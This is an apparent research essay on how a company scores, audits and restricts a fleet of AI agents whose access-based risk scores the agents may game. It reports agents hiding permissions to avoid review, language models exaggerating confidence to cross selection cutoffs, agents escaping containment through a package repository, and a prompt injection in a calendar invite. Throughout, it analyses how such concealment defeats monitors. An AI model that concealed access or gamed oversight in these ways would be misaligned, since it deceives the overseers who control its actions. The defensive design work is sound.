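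An agent's choice depends only on the product of p and Δ, so rare audits with heavy penalties deter as much hiding as frequent audits with light ones. But audits sometimes accuse honest agents, and heavier penalties do those agents more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers heavy penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts the harm prefers light penalties and more detection. They also find that overall welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to deter gaming, and falls if the firm audits more.

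Heavy penalties may not be possible for an agent instance. An instance that shuts down after its task can lose little more than the task, so Δ is close to 1. The company would then need to detect 95% of hiding, or 25% if the agent has the honest alternative. Developers have more to lose, such as permission to deploy agents without prior approval, so penalties probably work better on them.

### Sharp limits and gradual ones

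With a sharp limit, an agent scoring just above it can gain the full benefit of passing by hiding a single point of its risk score. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar cutoff, where a coordinator selects contributions from the agents that report the most confidence. In 50 artificial cases close to the cutoff, agents exaggerated enough to cross it 100% of the time when being selected was their only reward. A penalty for inaccurate reports reduced this to 28%.

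In those 50 cases, the agents' reports came from a program that calculated the most profitable report for each agent, not from language models. In a separate experiment on 200 web searches, the researchers gave the payoffs to language models: two versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the agents that had started below the cutoff, 95.8% crossed it when selection was the only reward, and 51.6% did so with the penalty. None crossed it when the researchers asked for their confidence again with no reward.

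The penalty fails near the cutoff because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, d, while the benefit of being selected, b, is fixed. If η is the weight on the penalty, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever b > ηd². With b = 0.1 and η = 1, for example, any agent within about 0.32 of the cutoff gains by crossing it. These results concern stated confidence, which an agent can change with no effort, so they don't show how often an agent would hide access. But they suggest that the language models respond strongly to a cutoff when they know the payoffs.

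Zhou and colleagues greatly reduced cutoff crossing by cancelling the benefit of being selected. When the models could use a tool to calculate their payoffs, 75.3% crossed the cutoff with the penalty alone, compared with 2.1% and 0.8% under two schemes that also removed the benefit. A company can't easily remove the benefit of access, but it can reduce what an agent gains by avoiding a review. If reviews take a minute instead of a day, that gain might fall from 1 to 0.3. An agent would then lose more by hiding even one point, at 0.4, than it would gain by avoiding the review, so the original limit of 6 works.

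Another option is to make the limit gradual by reviewing some agents at random.

| Score shown | Chance of review |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | 0% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Hiding a point lowers the chance of review by at most 35 percentage points, so the agent gains at most 0.35 and loses 0.4. No agent benefits from hiding anything, and the company still reviews everyone at 6 or more, though it reviews some agents at 4 and 5 unnecessarily. The company should draw the lot only once per task, since otherwise an agent could keep withdrawing and resubmitting a request until it avoided review.

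This fits a result by Braverman and Garg, summarised in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024). When agents differ on a single scale, a rule with random decisions can be more accurate than a fixed one, and the best such rule gives agents no reason to game it. However, randomness doesn't solve the problem when hiding costs 0.05. The chance of review would then have to fall by less than 5 percentage points for each one-point drop in the score, so the company would still have to review more than 70% of agents with a score of 0.

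This seems to conflict with Ahmadi, Blum and Yang's own results, in which a scorer does better in the long run by drawing a rule first and showing it to the agent than by announcing only the probabilities. In the example above, showing the draw would work much worse for the scorer. The gradual limit is equivalent to drawing a limit of 4, 5 or 6 with chances of 30%, 35% and 35%. An agent at 6 that saw the draw would hide one point under a limit of 6 and two under a limit of 5, so it would avoid review 70% of the time.

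The difference probably comes from the settings. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang assume that the scorer is still learning the rule while an adversary chooses which agents arrive. The example assumes that the company already knows the true threshold and the cost of hiding. A company that knows both should make the draw after the agent has acted.

### How much weight to give data that agents can change

The company also has to decide how strongly the score should depend on each input. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that it should respond less to data that agents can manipulate than its own statistics suggest. In their model, the scorer estimates an agent's true level, η, by multiplying the observed data, x, by a weight, β, and adding a constant. The agent responds to the weight, so that

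x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is the agent's own ability to game the data, and m is how easy the data is to change in general. An agent that wants a low access-based score would push x down instead of up, but the mathematics is the same.

Agents differ in how much they game the data. If they all gamed it by the same amount, the scorer could correct for it by changing the constant. But an agent that shows little access may have little or may be good at hiding it, and a larger weight makes these two cases harder to distinguish because it encourages more hiding.

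Frankel and Kartik give the example of a scorer that starts with a weight of 1, based on data from before anyone responded to the scoring. As it collects new data and updates the weight, it may settle at what they call a fixed point, such as 0.7, where a regression on the latest data gives 0.7 again. But the scorer would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, even though a regression on the resulting data would give about 0.75.

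A simple version of the model comes close to these numbers. Suppose m = 1, the true levels have a variance of 1, and gaming ability has a variance of v and is unrelated to the true level. With the best constant, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + vβ⁴.

The first term is the error from underweighting real differences between agents, and the second is the error from gaming. The table uses v = 0.875.

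| Weight | How the company chose it | Weight suggested by the new data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignoring the data | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fitting it before agents responded | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | Updating until it stopped changing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Committing to a lower weight | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement comes from using data that agents produced after they knew about the rule. Committing to the lower weight reduces the error by only about another 9%. It helps because setting the weight slightly below the fixed point hardly affects how well it fits the data, but reduces gaming straight away.

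The commitment may be hard to keep, because every new analysis will seem to show that the weight is too low. The company could write the weight into its policy and exclude it from automatic updates.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to permissions. First, Frankel and Kartik assume that agents only game the data and never improve. If a high weight on computing leads agents to give up computing permanently, cutting the weight would lose that benefit. Second, they seek estimates that are accurate on average, whereas the company mainly wants to catch dangerous combinations. If the company cut the points for computing from 4 to 2, agent A would score 5 and fall below the limit of 6, although it could still start a copy of the model.

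The company should therefore cut the weight of inputs that are easy to fake and add little information, such as an agent's description of its own task. For a permission that makes serious harm possible, it should keep the weight and get better records. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion about audits, which let a scorer keep using an informative feature it would otherwise have to discount or drop.

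### Retraining the rule

Frankel and Kartik's fixed point is an example of a stable point in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A rule is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same rule again. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes a stable rule from an optimal one, which gives the best results once people have responded. In the table above, a weight of 0.7 is stable and 0.6 is roughly optimal, so a company that retrains until the rule stops changing may end up with the wrong weight.

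Retraining doesn't always converge, either. According to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining converges to a single stable point if the data is not too sensitive to changes in the rule. To see what can happen otherwise in the simple model, suppose the company refits the weight each month and agents adjust fully before the next refit.

| Month | Weight when v = 0.875 | Weight when v = 10 |
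|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Eventually | 0.70 | Alternates between 0.11 and 0.89 |

When agents differ greatly in their ability to game the score, the company keeps overreacting. A high weight causes so much hiding that the data looks worthless, so the company gives it almost no weight. Agents then stop hiding, the data looks reliable again, and the weight goes back up. In this example, the company could avoid the swings by moving the weight only halfway to the new estimate each month, which brings it close to 0.39 by the fourth month.

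The convergence result is less helpful for a sharp limit. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction relies on agents' features changing smoothly with the rule. In the limit example they jump, because when the limit moves from 6 to 5, an agent at 7 stops hiding altogether and the score it shows rises from 5 to 7.

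Retraining a sharp limit can also undo a good choice. Suppose the company has lowered the limit to 4, and every agent responds in its own best interest. Agents at 4 and 5 now show a score of 3, and agents at 6 or more show their true scores. Nobody shows a 4 or a 5, so a limit of 6 looks just as accurate on this data as a limit of 4. If the company goes back to 6 because it seems less strict, agents at 6 and 7 will start hiding again.

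*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable rule may not exist, or may be too hard to compute, and studies mixtures of rules instead. A company that draws its limit at random is using such a mixture.

### Which side adapts faster

How often the company should update its rule depends on how fast its agents adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower side effectively moves first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can adapt to it, so its designer has to plan for their response. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for its response.

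Retraining a scoring rule quickly lets agents influence it. Zrnic and colleagues cite drivers for ride-sharing platforms who sign off together, wait for the apparent shortage to raise prices, and then sign back on. An access-based score would have the same weakness if the company set its limit each day at the level that 5% of agents exceed. Developers could raise the limit by giving all their agents permissions they don't need.

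Zrnic and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a common type of model, both the scorer and the agents can prefer that the agents move first. They assume that agents learn gradually and that one side adapts clearly faster than the other.

An agent instance can react to a refusal within seconds, much faster than any company revises its policy. The company therefore moves first and should choose its limit with the agent's response in mind, as Hardt and colleagues suggest. A developer who changes an agent's setup twice a year is slower than a company that refits its score every week. With such developers, the company may do better to update less often, or to base its updates on records that developers can't inflate.

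### What to tell agents about the rule

Many organisations keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model produces many decisions to learn from.

Keeping the rule secret can even increase a scorer's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models agents that can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules in which recent ones count for more. In the worst case, the scorer makes many times as many mistakes as it would if it revealed the rule. One of the factors in this increase is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long agents remember old rules. This factor is 10 when γ is 0.9.

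Secrecy can backfire partly because agents that see the rule behave more predictably. In the usual model, an agent that can't get accepted leaves its features unchanged, so the scorer sees its true features. An agent that has to guess the rule may change its features anyway, and the scorer can no longer tell what they were originally. These are worst-case results for a scorer that doesn't randomise, in a setting where some rule would make no mistakes, so they don't show that secrecy usually backfires.

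Revealing part of the rule is sometimes better than revealing all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a scorer can release enough information to help qualified agents pass, but not enough for unqualified agents to pass.

For example, suppose the company will review any agent that shows computing access, and an agent gains 1 by avoiding review. Some agents have both computing and internet access but no longer need computing, and would lose 0.4 by giving it up for good. Others still need it and can only hide it, which would lose them 0.6.

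| What the company says | Expected gain from no longer showing computing | Agents that don't need computing | Agents that need computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing triggers a review | 1 | Give it up | Hide it |
| Either computing or internet access triggers a review | 0.5 | Give it up | Leave it visible |
| One of the four permissions triggers a review | 0.25 | Keep it | Leave it visible |

The agents treat the possibilities as equally likely. The middle statement works best because it is the only one that leads agents to improve without leading others to hide anything. But it works only until agents discover which permission matters, which they could learn from a few refusals.

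A company should tell agents and developers how to lower their scores honestly, including which permissions count and how to give them up permanently. It can withhold details that are mainly useful for gaming the score, such as when it calculates scores and which records it compares. But it shouldn't rely on those details staying secret, especially from developers.

### How well language-model agents fit the theory

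Most of these results assume that the scorer knows how hard it is to game the score, that agents' goals stay the same, and that agents choose the response that is best for them. Each assumption is doubtful for agents based on language models.

The company has no direct measure of the burden of hiding access, but it can estimate it from agents' behaviour. Suppose agents must score below 6, and those with true scores of 6 and 7 hide points but those at 8 don't. The burden of hiding each point is then between a third and a half of what an agent gains by getting below the limit. This estimate can quickly go out of date, because an agent that finds an easy way to hide access may share it with the rest, as agents did on the message board in July.

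How much an estimation error matters depends on the rule. Hardt and colleagues' spam classifier worked even when the costs it used were only roughly correct. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, two schemes selected exactly the right agents 100% of the time when the benefit of being selected was estimated correctly. With a 5% error in that estimate, one scheme did so 46.5% of the time and the other about 15%. Those decisions depended on a sharp cutoff, where a small error can change who is selected.

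An agent's goals depend on its instructions and its task, so the same model can gain very different amounts from avoiding a review. If a review would only delay the task, the gain might be 1. If the agent can't finish without going over the limit, the gain might be 3. At 0.4 per point, it would then hide up to seven points, and no limit would work. Wording can also matter, as METR found for cheating on tests. The company should measure responses separately for different kinds of task, and repeat the measurements when it changes the model or its instructions.

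Language models don't always find their best response, either. In the experiment where they had a tool to calculate payoffs, the models chose the most profitable report 78.3% of the time under the accuracy penalty alone. They also crossed the cutoff more often (75.3%) than models without the tool did in the other experiment (51.6%), although the two setups differed. A company shouldn't rely on its agents being bad at this calculation, since many can write a program to do it.

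Agents may also respond when they have nothing to gain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent most of their effort on a check that didn't exist. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best response to a partly known rule is intractable in general, so even a capable agent may have to guess.

A company can allow for this by calculating each rule's results twice, once assuming every agent responds perfectly and once assuming no agent responds at all. The table shows both sets of results for six agents with true scores from 3 to 8, where the company wants to review three of the agents.

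| Rule | Dangerous agents missed if all respond | Dangerous agents missed if none respond | Unnecessary reviews if all respond | Unnecessary reviews if none respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradual limit | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gradual limit gives the same result either way, and agents have no reason to hide anything, so the company's records stay accurate. The limit still depends on the estimated cost of hiding. If the real cost is 0.3 per point instead of 0.4, the agent at 6 can hide three points for 0.9 and avoid review. The company could prevent this by making the chance of review fall more slowly as scores drop, to 75% at a score of 5, 50% at 4 and 25% at 3. It would then expect 1.5 unnecessary reviews among the six agents instead of 0.95.

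## Checking whether the score still predicts and limiting what depends on it

A good rule can stop identifying a company's dangerous agents within months, and the average score won't show whether this has happened. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that words typical of language models became more common in research abstracts and then less common. Researchers may have stopped using models, or they may have kept using them and edited out the words. A fall in a fleet's average access score is just as ambiguous, so the company needs more specific signs.

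### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

| Sign | How gaming could cause it | An innocent cause | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores crowd just below the limit | Agents hide just enough access to avoid review | A common setup happens to score 5, or agents have given up access they don't need | Reachable and pooled scores, which also fall if the reduction is real |
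| Many incidents involve low scorers | Dangerous agents use access that the score misses | Most agents are low scorers | The incident rate at each score, compared over time |
| Requests cluster just after scoring | Agents wait until the company has calculated the score | Scheduled jobs start at that hour | Moving the scoring time for a random half of the agents |
| Held and used access drift apart | Agents use credentials that aren't in their records, or developers request spare permissions to give up later | Slow logs, seasonal work or new tools | A dated record of each agent's approved access |

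The second sign is easy to misread. Suppose 9,500 instances score low and 0.1% of them cause an incident, while 500 score high and 1% of those do. The company should expect about 9.5 incidents from low scorers and 5 from high scorers. Most incidents would then come from low scorers, even though a high scorer is ten times as likely to cause one.

The fourth sign covers two problems. If an agent uses access it doesn't appear to hold, it may have another agent's credential, and the company should investigate at once. An agent that holds far more access than it uses may only have a developer who granted more than it needs. Dutta and Moharir recommend keeping a versioned record of each agent's authority to help with both problems. Reviewers can compare versions before a release, and investigators can use the record after an incident.

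The company also has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares an agent's recent written reasoning with approved examples. For the riskiest tier, it compares 100 recent samples with 500 approved ones. When they set the alarm threshold by splitting the approved samples in half, the monitor flagged about 90% of agents that hadn't changed, instead of the intended 5%.

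The cause was sample size. The variance of the difference between two averages depends on the sum of 1/n for the two samples, which is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 fixed the problem. Similarly, a company that checks for crowding every week should set its alarm using the normal variation between weeks, because yearly figures vary much less.

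### How restrictions hide the score's mistakes

Incident rates are also hard to interpret because the company restricts the agents it expects to cause incidents. If a restricted agent causes no harm, it may have been harmless all along, or the restriction may have worked. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed, and the observed cases are not a random sample.

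Suppose 10% of high-scoring agents and 3% of low-scoring agents would cause an incident if nobody intervened, and restrictions cut the rate for high-scoring agents to 2%. High-scoring agents now look safer than low-scoring ones. If the company refits its score to the resulting incident records, it will conclude that dangerous permissions are harmless. It may then lift the restrictions on high-scoring agents, and their incident rate will return to 10%.

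Medical risk scores have the same problem. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new score fitted to those women's outcomes would underestimate the risk for similar patients, possibly by enough that they go untreated.

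One solution is a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group whose treatment the score doesn't influence. With a medical risk score, doctors treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and researchers fit the next version of the score to their outcomes. Using high scorers who happened to go untreated isn't enough, because doctors may have had a reason not to treat them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares a random holdout to a clinical trial, but warns that patients in the holdout lose any benefit of the score.

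A holdout group that is too small makes the score less accurate for everyone else, while one that is too large leaves more people without the score's protection. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a well-chosen holdout can limit the growth of the total loss to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. If the population grows eightfold, the loss grows about fourfold.

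To test the score, a company could exempt a random group of agents from score-based restrictions and calculate their scores afterwards. It shouldn't exempt agents if a single failure could be disastrous, such as those with access to both computing power and the model weights. It could instead test those agents in an isolated copy of the system with decoy credentials, although they may realise they are being tested.

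The holdout group may also be too small to include rare incidents. If one instance in 1,000 causes an incident, a group of 300 has a 74% chance of having no incidents. The company should therefore count more common events that often come before harm too, such as attempts to use another agent's credential.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for only 25% of cases, and half of those outcomes are bad. If the other outcomes could be anything, the overall rate of bad outcomes is somewhere between 12.5% and 87.5%, however large the dataset. The range narrows if the odds of a bad outcome among hidden cases are between half and twice the odds among observed ones. The rate among hidden cases is then between one third and two thirds, so the overall rate is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

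The limit on the odds has to come from outside the data. That limit would be hard to justify for agents that conceal access, because they influence which cases stay hidden.

Mansouri also gives a method for choosing which hidden outcomes to recover first. It ranks them by how much recovering each one would reduce uncertainty about a predictor's largest errors, relative to its cost. In an experiment on loans, Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing them by this method removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for choosing at random.

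### How many low scorers to audit

Low scorers are also hidden, because usually nobody examines them closely. An audit of a low scorer should look for access the score missed by checking the instance's files, sub-agents and shared credentials, and the logs of the services it used.

Assume that an audit never misses concealed access. If a share q of low-scored instances conceal high access, the chance that n independent random audits find none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 2%, the company needs at least 149 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is at most 0.05.

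If each audit detects a concealing instance with probability d, the company should replace q with q × d.

| Share of concealed access that audits detect | Audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 50% | 299 |
| 10% | 1,497 |

These figures assume that misses are independent. If every concealing instance is a copy that uses the same hiding method, and there is a 50% chance that the audit can't detect that method, then repeating the audit can't raise the chance of a finding above 50%. The company would need a second type of audit that relies on different records. It can also plant concealed access and see whether its auditors find it.

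Copies also make audits less likely to find concealed access when the company picks audits in batches. Suppose all copies of a given setup behave alike, and 2% of setups conceal access. If the company picks 15 setups at random and audits ten copies of each, it does 150 audits but has only a 26% chance of finding a setup that conceals access. Auditing one copy from each of 149 setups would give it a much higher chance.

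Even 149 clean audits suggest only that fewer than 2% of low scorers conceal high access, which could still be almost 200 instances in a fleet with 10,000 low scorers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits.

The company can reduce the number of audits by concentrating on suspicious instances. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a mathematical study of security inspections, treats this as a choice between paying for more inspections and paying for better information about where to look. For example, if a quarter of low scorers show one of the signs in the table, and this quarter includes 80% of the concealing instances, then 6.4% of the instances in that quarter are concealing, and the company needs only 46 audits.

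But agents or developers may learn which signs trigger an audit. If only 10% of concealing instances still show these signs, the rate of concealment in the suspicious quarter falls to 0.8%, and the company needs 373 audits there. It should keep choosing some audits completely at random, to find cases without the usual signs and to measure whether the signs still predict concealment.

### Restricting the riskiest agents or everyone

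If audits find a lot of concealed access, the company may do better to restrict every agent than to rely on the score. Suppose the riskiest 5% of instances hold 80% of the fleet's capacity to start copies, such as GPU quotas, and a uniform cap would remove half of all capacity. Targeted limits would remove whatever capacity the company finds in the riskiest group, up to 80% of the total, and leave the other instances alone.

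If a share e of that group's capacity escapes detection, targeting removes 80% × (1 − e) of the fleet's total capacity. This exceeds 50% only when e is less than 37.5%.

| Share of the riskiest group's capacity that escapes | Fleet capacity left after targeting | Fleet capacity left after the uniform cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% | 50% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 50% |

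The comparison favors the uniform cap by assuming that nobody evades it. A developer can evade a per-instance cap by starting more instances, unless the company applies the cap to the whole task tree. If a fifth of the capacity that the cap should remove escapes, the cap removes only 40%, and targeting is better as long as less than half of the riskiest group's capacity escapes.

The calculation also assumes that the distribution of capacity across agents doesn't change. If developers respond to targeting by spreading capacity across many agents, the top 5% might hold only 40% of it. Even perfect targeting would then remove less capacity than the uniform cap would.

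Total capacity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Each open-weight copy in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues had four GPUs, so halving a 16-GPU quota still leaves enough for two copies. If a single copy would be unacceptable, the company should count the instances that can start even one.

The company can use random audits to estimate the share of capacity that escapes the score. Suppose it audits 500 of 10,000 low scorers and finds ten that each conceal enough capacity for four copies. At that rate, all 10,000 would conceal capacity for 800 copies. If the score has correctly flagged capacity for another 1,200, about 40% is escaping, which slightly favours the uniform cap. But with only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 24% to 55%, so the company would need more audits to choose confidently.

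The choice also depends on how much useful work each approach interrupts. In a fleet of 1,000 instances, perfect targeting affects 50 and the uniform cap affects all 1,000. If 10% of instances have a task that needs more capacity than the cap allows, the cap interrupts 100 tasks. Targeting interrupts at most 50, plus those of any safe agents it restricts by mistake, but the tasks it interrupts may be the company's most valuable.

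The company can also combine a cap with targeting. A mild cap that removes 20% of every agent's capacity leaves the riskiest group with 64% of the fleet's original total. If targeting then misses 37.5% of what that group still has, it removes another 40% of the original total. The fleet keeps 40% of its original capacity, compared with 50% under either method alone. The mild cap would probably also interrupt less ordinary work than the strict one.

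### Rules that no score can relax

Targeted limits fail when the score does, so the company also needs protection that doesn't depend on the score. Surapani and colleagues argue that risk scoring must not replace deterministic checks for constraints that the company never wants to trade away. A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, so the same facts always produce the same result. For example, a company could forbid agents from sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. It would then use the score only to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval or more detailed logging.

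They illustrate this with a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. When the assistant tries to read the salary record, the system refuses because the task covers only the calendar. It also blocks the email because the user never gave the assistant permission to send one. The system can refuse both actions without recognising the instruction as hostile or estimating how risky the assistant is.

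Repeated attempts are another reason to use fixed rules. Surapani and colleagues consider a failure rate of a few percent unacceptable for irreversible actions because an attacker can try again. If a check stops 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed rule that correctly covers the action blocks every attempt.

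Fixed rules, which apply whatever an agent's score, also reduce the reward for gaming the score. If a low score automatically lets an agent use computing power together with the weights, the agent may benefit from hiding some of its access. A lower score doesn't help an agent get that combination if a person must always approve it.

But agents may also try to get around fixed rules. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but in July they got out through the package repository. Surapani and colleagues describe how the position of a check affects what can get past it. A check next to the model has access to the task, but a sub-agent may bypass it by calling the tool another way. Placing the check at the email service covers every message, though the check may lack information about why the agent is sending it. They recommend several layers of checks, because no single position both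 gives access to the whole task and controls the final action.

A rule can also stop useful work. The experiments with *RATION* included Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a written policy. On AgentDojo, agents completed 80.9% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 86.0% without a defence. On AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans as they work, Progent cut completion from 68.3% to 6.7%. Progent reduced successful attacks to 7.1% on AgentDojo and 2.2% on AgentDyn, so it would have looked better on AgentDyn if attacks were the only measure.

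Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost never report how often a system refuses legitimate actions. They also warn that developers will bypass a controlled system if it is harder to use than an uncontrolled one. The developers' agents may then disappear from the company's records, which would make the score less accurate.

A fixed rule is most justified for an action that could do irreversible harm and that ordinary tasks almost never need. For most agents, starting a copy of the company's model is such an action. The rule should apply to pooled access, since otherwise C and D could each obey it and still start a copy together. Before enforcing a rule, the company can test it on past tasks to see which legitimate actions it would have refused. If agents have good reason to break the rule in many tasks, a score with human review is probably better.

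### What to do when the score stops predicting

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a graded response to alarms from their reasoning monitor. If the change in an agent's reasoning exceeds the alarm threshold by up to 50%, a person reviews a random sample of its recent reasoning while the agent keeps running. If the change is larger, or the alarm lasts too long, the system quarantines the agent and blocks any agents that depend on it. The agent must pass a full set of tests before it can return. When a provider changes the underlying model, the system suspends the agent immediately, because the old baseline no longer applies.

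A gradual response suits a slow change in reasoning. It may be too slow for an access-based score, since agents can gain dangerous access within hours, as they did in July. A company that finds signs of gaming should start with protections that it can quickly apply and later reverse:

1. Stop using low scores to grant dangerous permissions automatically. Keep the fixed rules in force, and send those requests to a person.
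2. Save the relevant records somewhere the agents can't change them, and pause automatic updates to the score. Otherwise, the company may refit the score to data that agents have already gamed.
3. Check for ordinary causes, including a new model version, a new tool or a fault in the logs.
4. Audit a random sample of low scorers as well as the suspicious ones. If an audit finds concealed access, isolate every instance that shares the setup or credentials, and replace the credentials.
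5. If too much capacity is escaping, or the company can't yet tell how much, apply a temporary uniform cap to the dangerous permissions. Allow agents to finish or undo work that would be unsafe to leave incomplete.
6. Add the missing access to the score and recalculate it for the whole fleet. Then test the new version on agents that know about it, and use the holdout group to check whether it predicts what unrestricted agents do.

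The company can skip the later steps if the third step fully explains the signs. If it doesn't, the cap should stay until new random audits, including some that look for planted cases, show that the repaired score detects most concealed access. The company can then lift the cap for one type of task at a time, starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.
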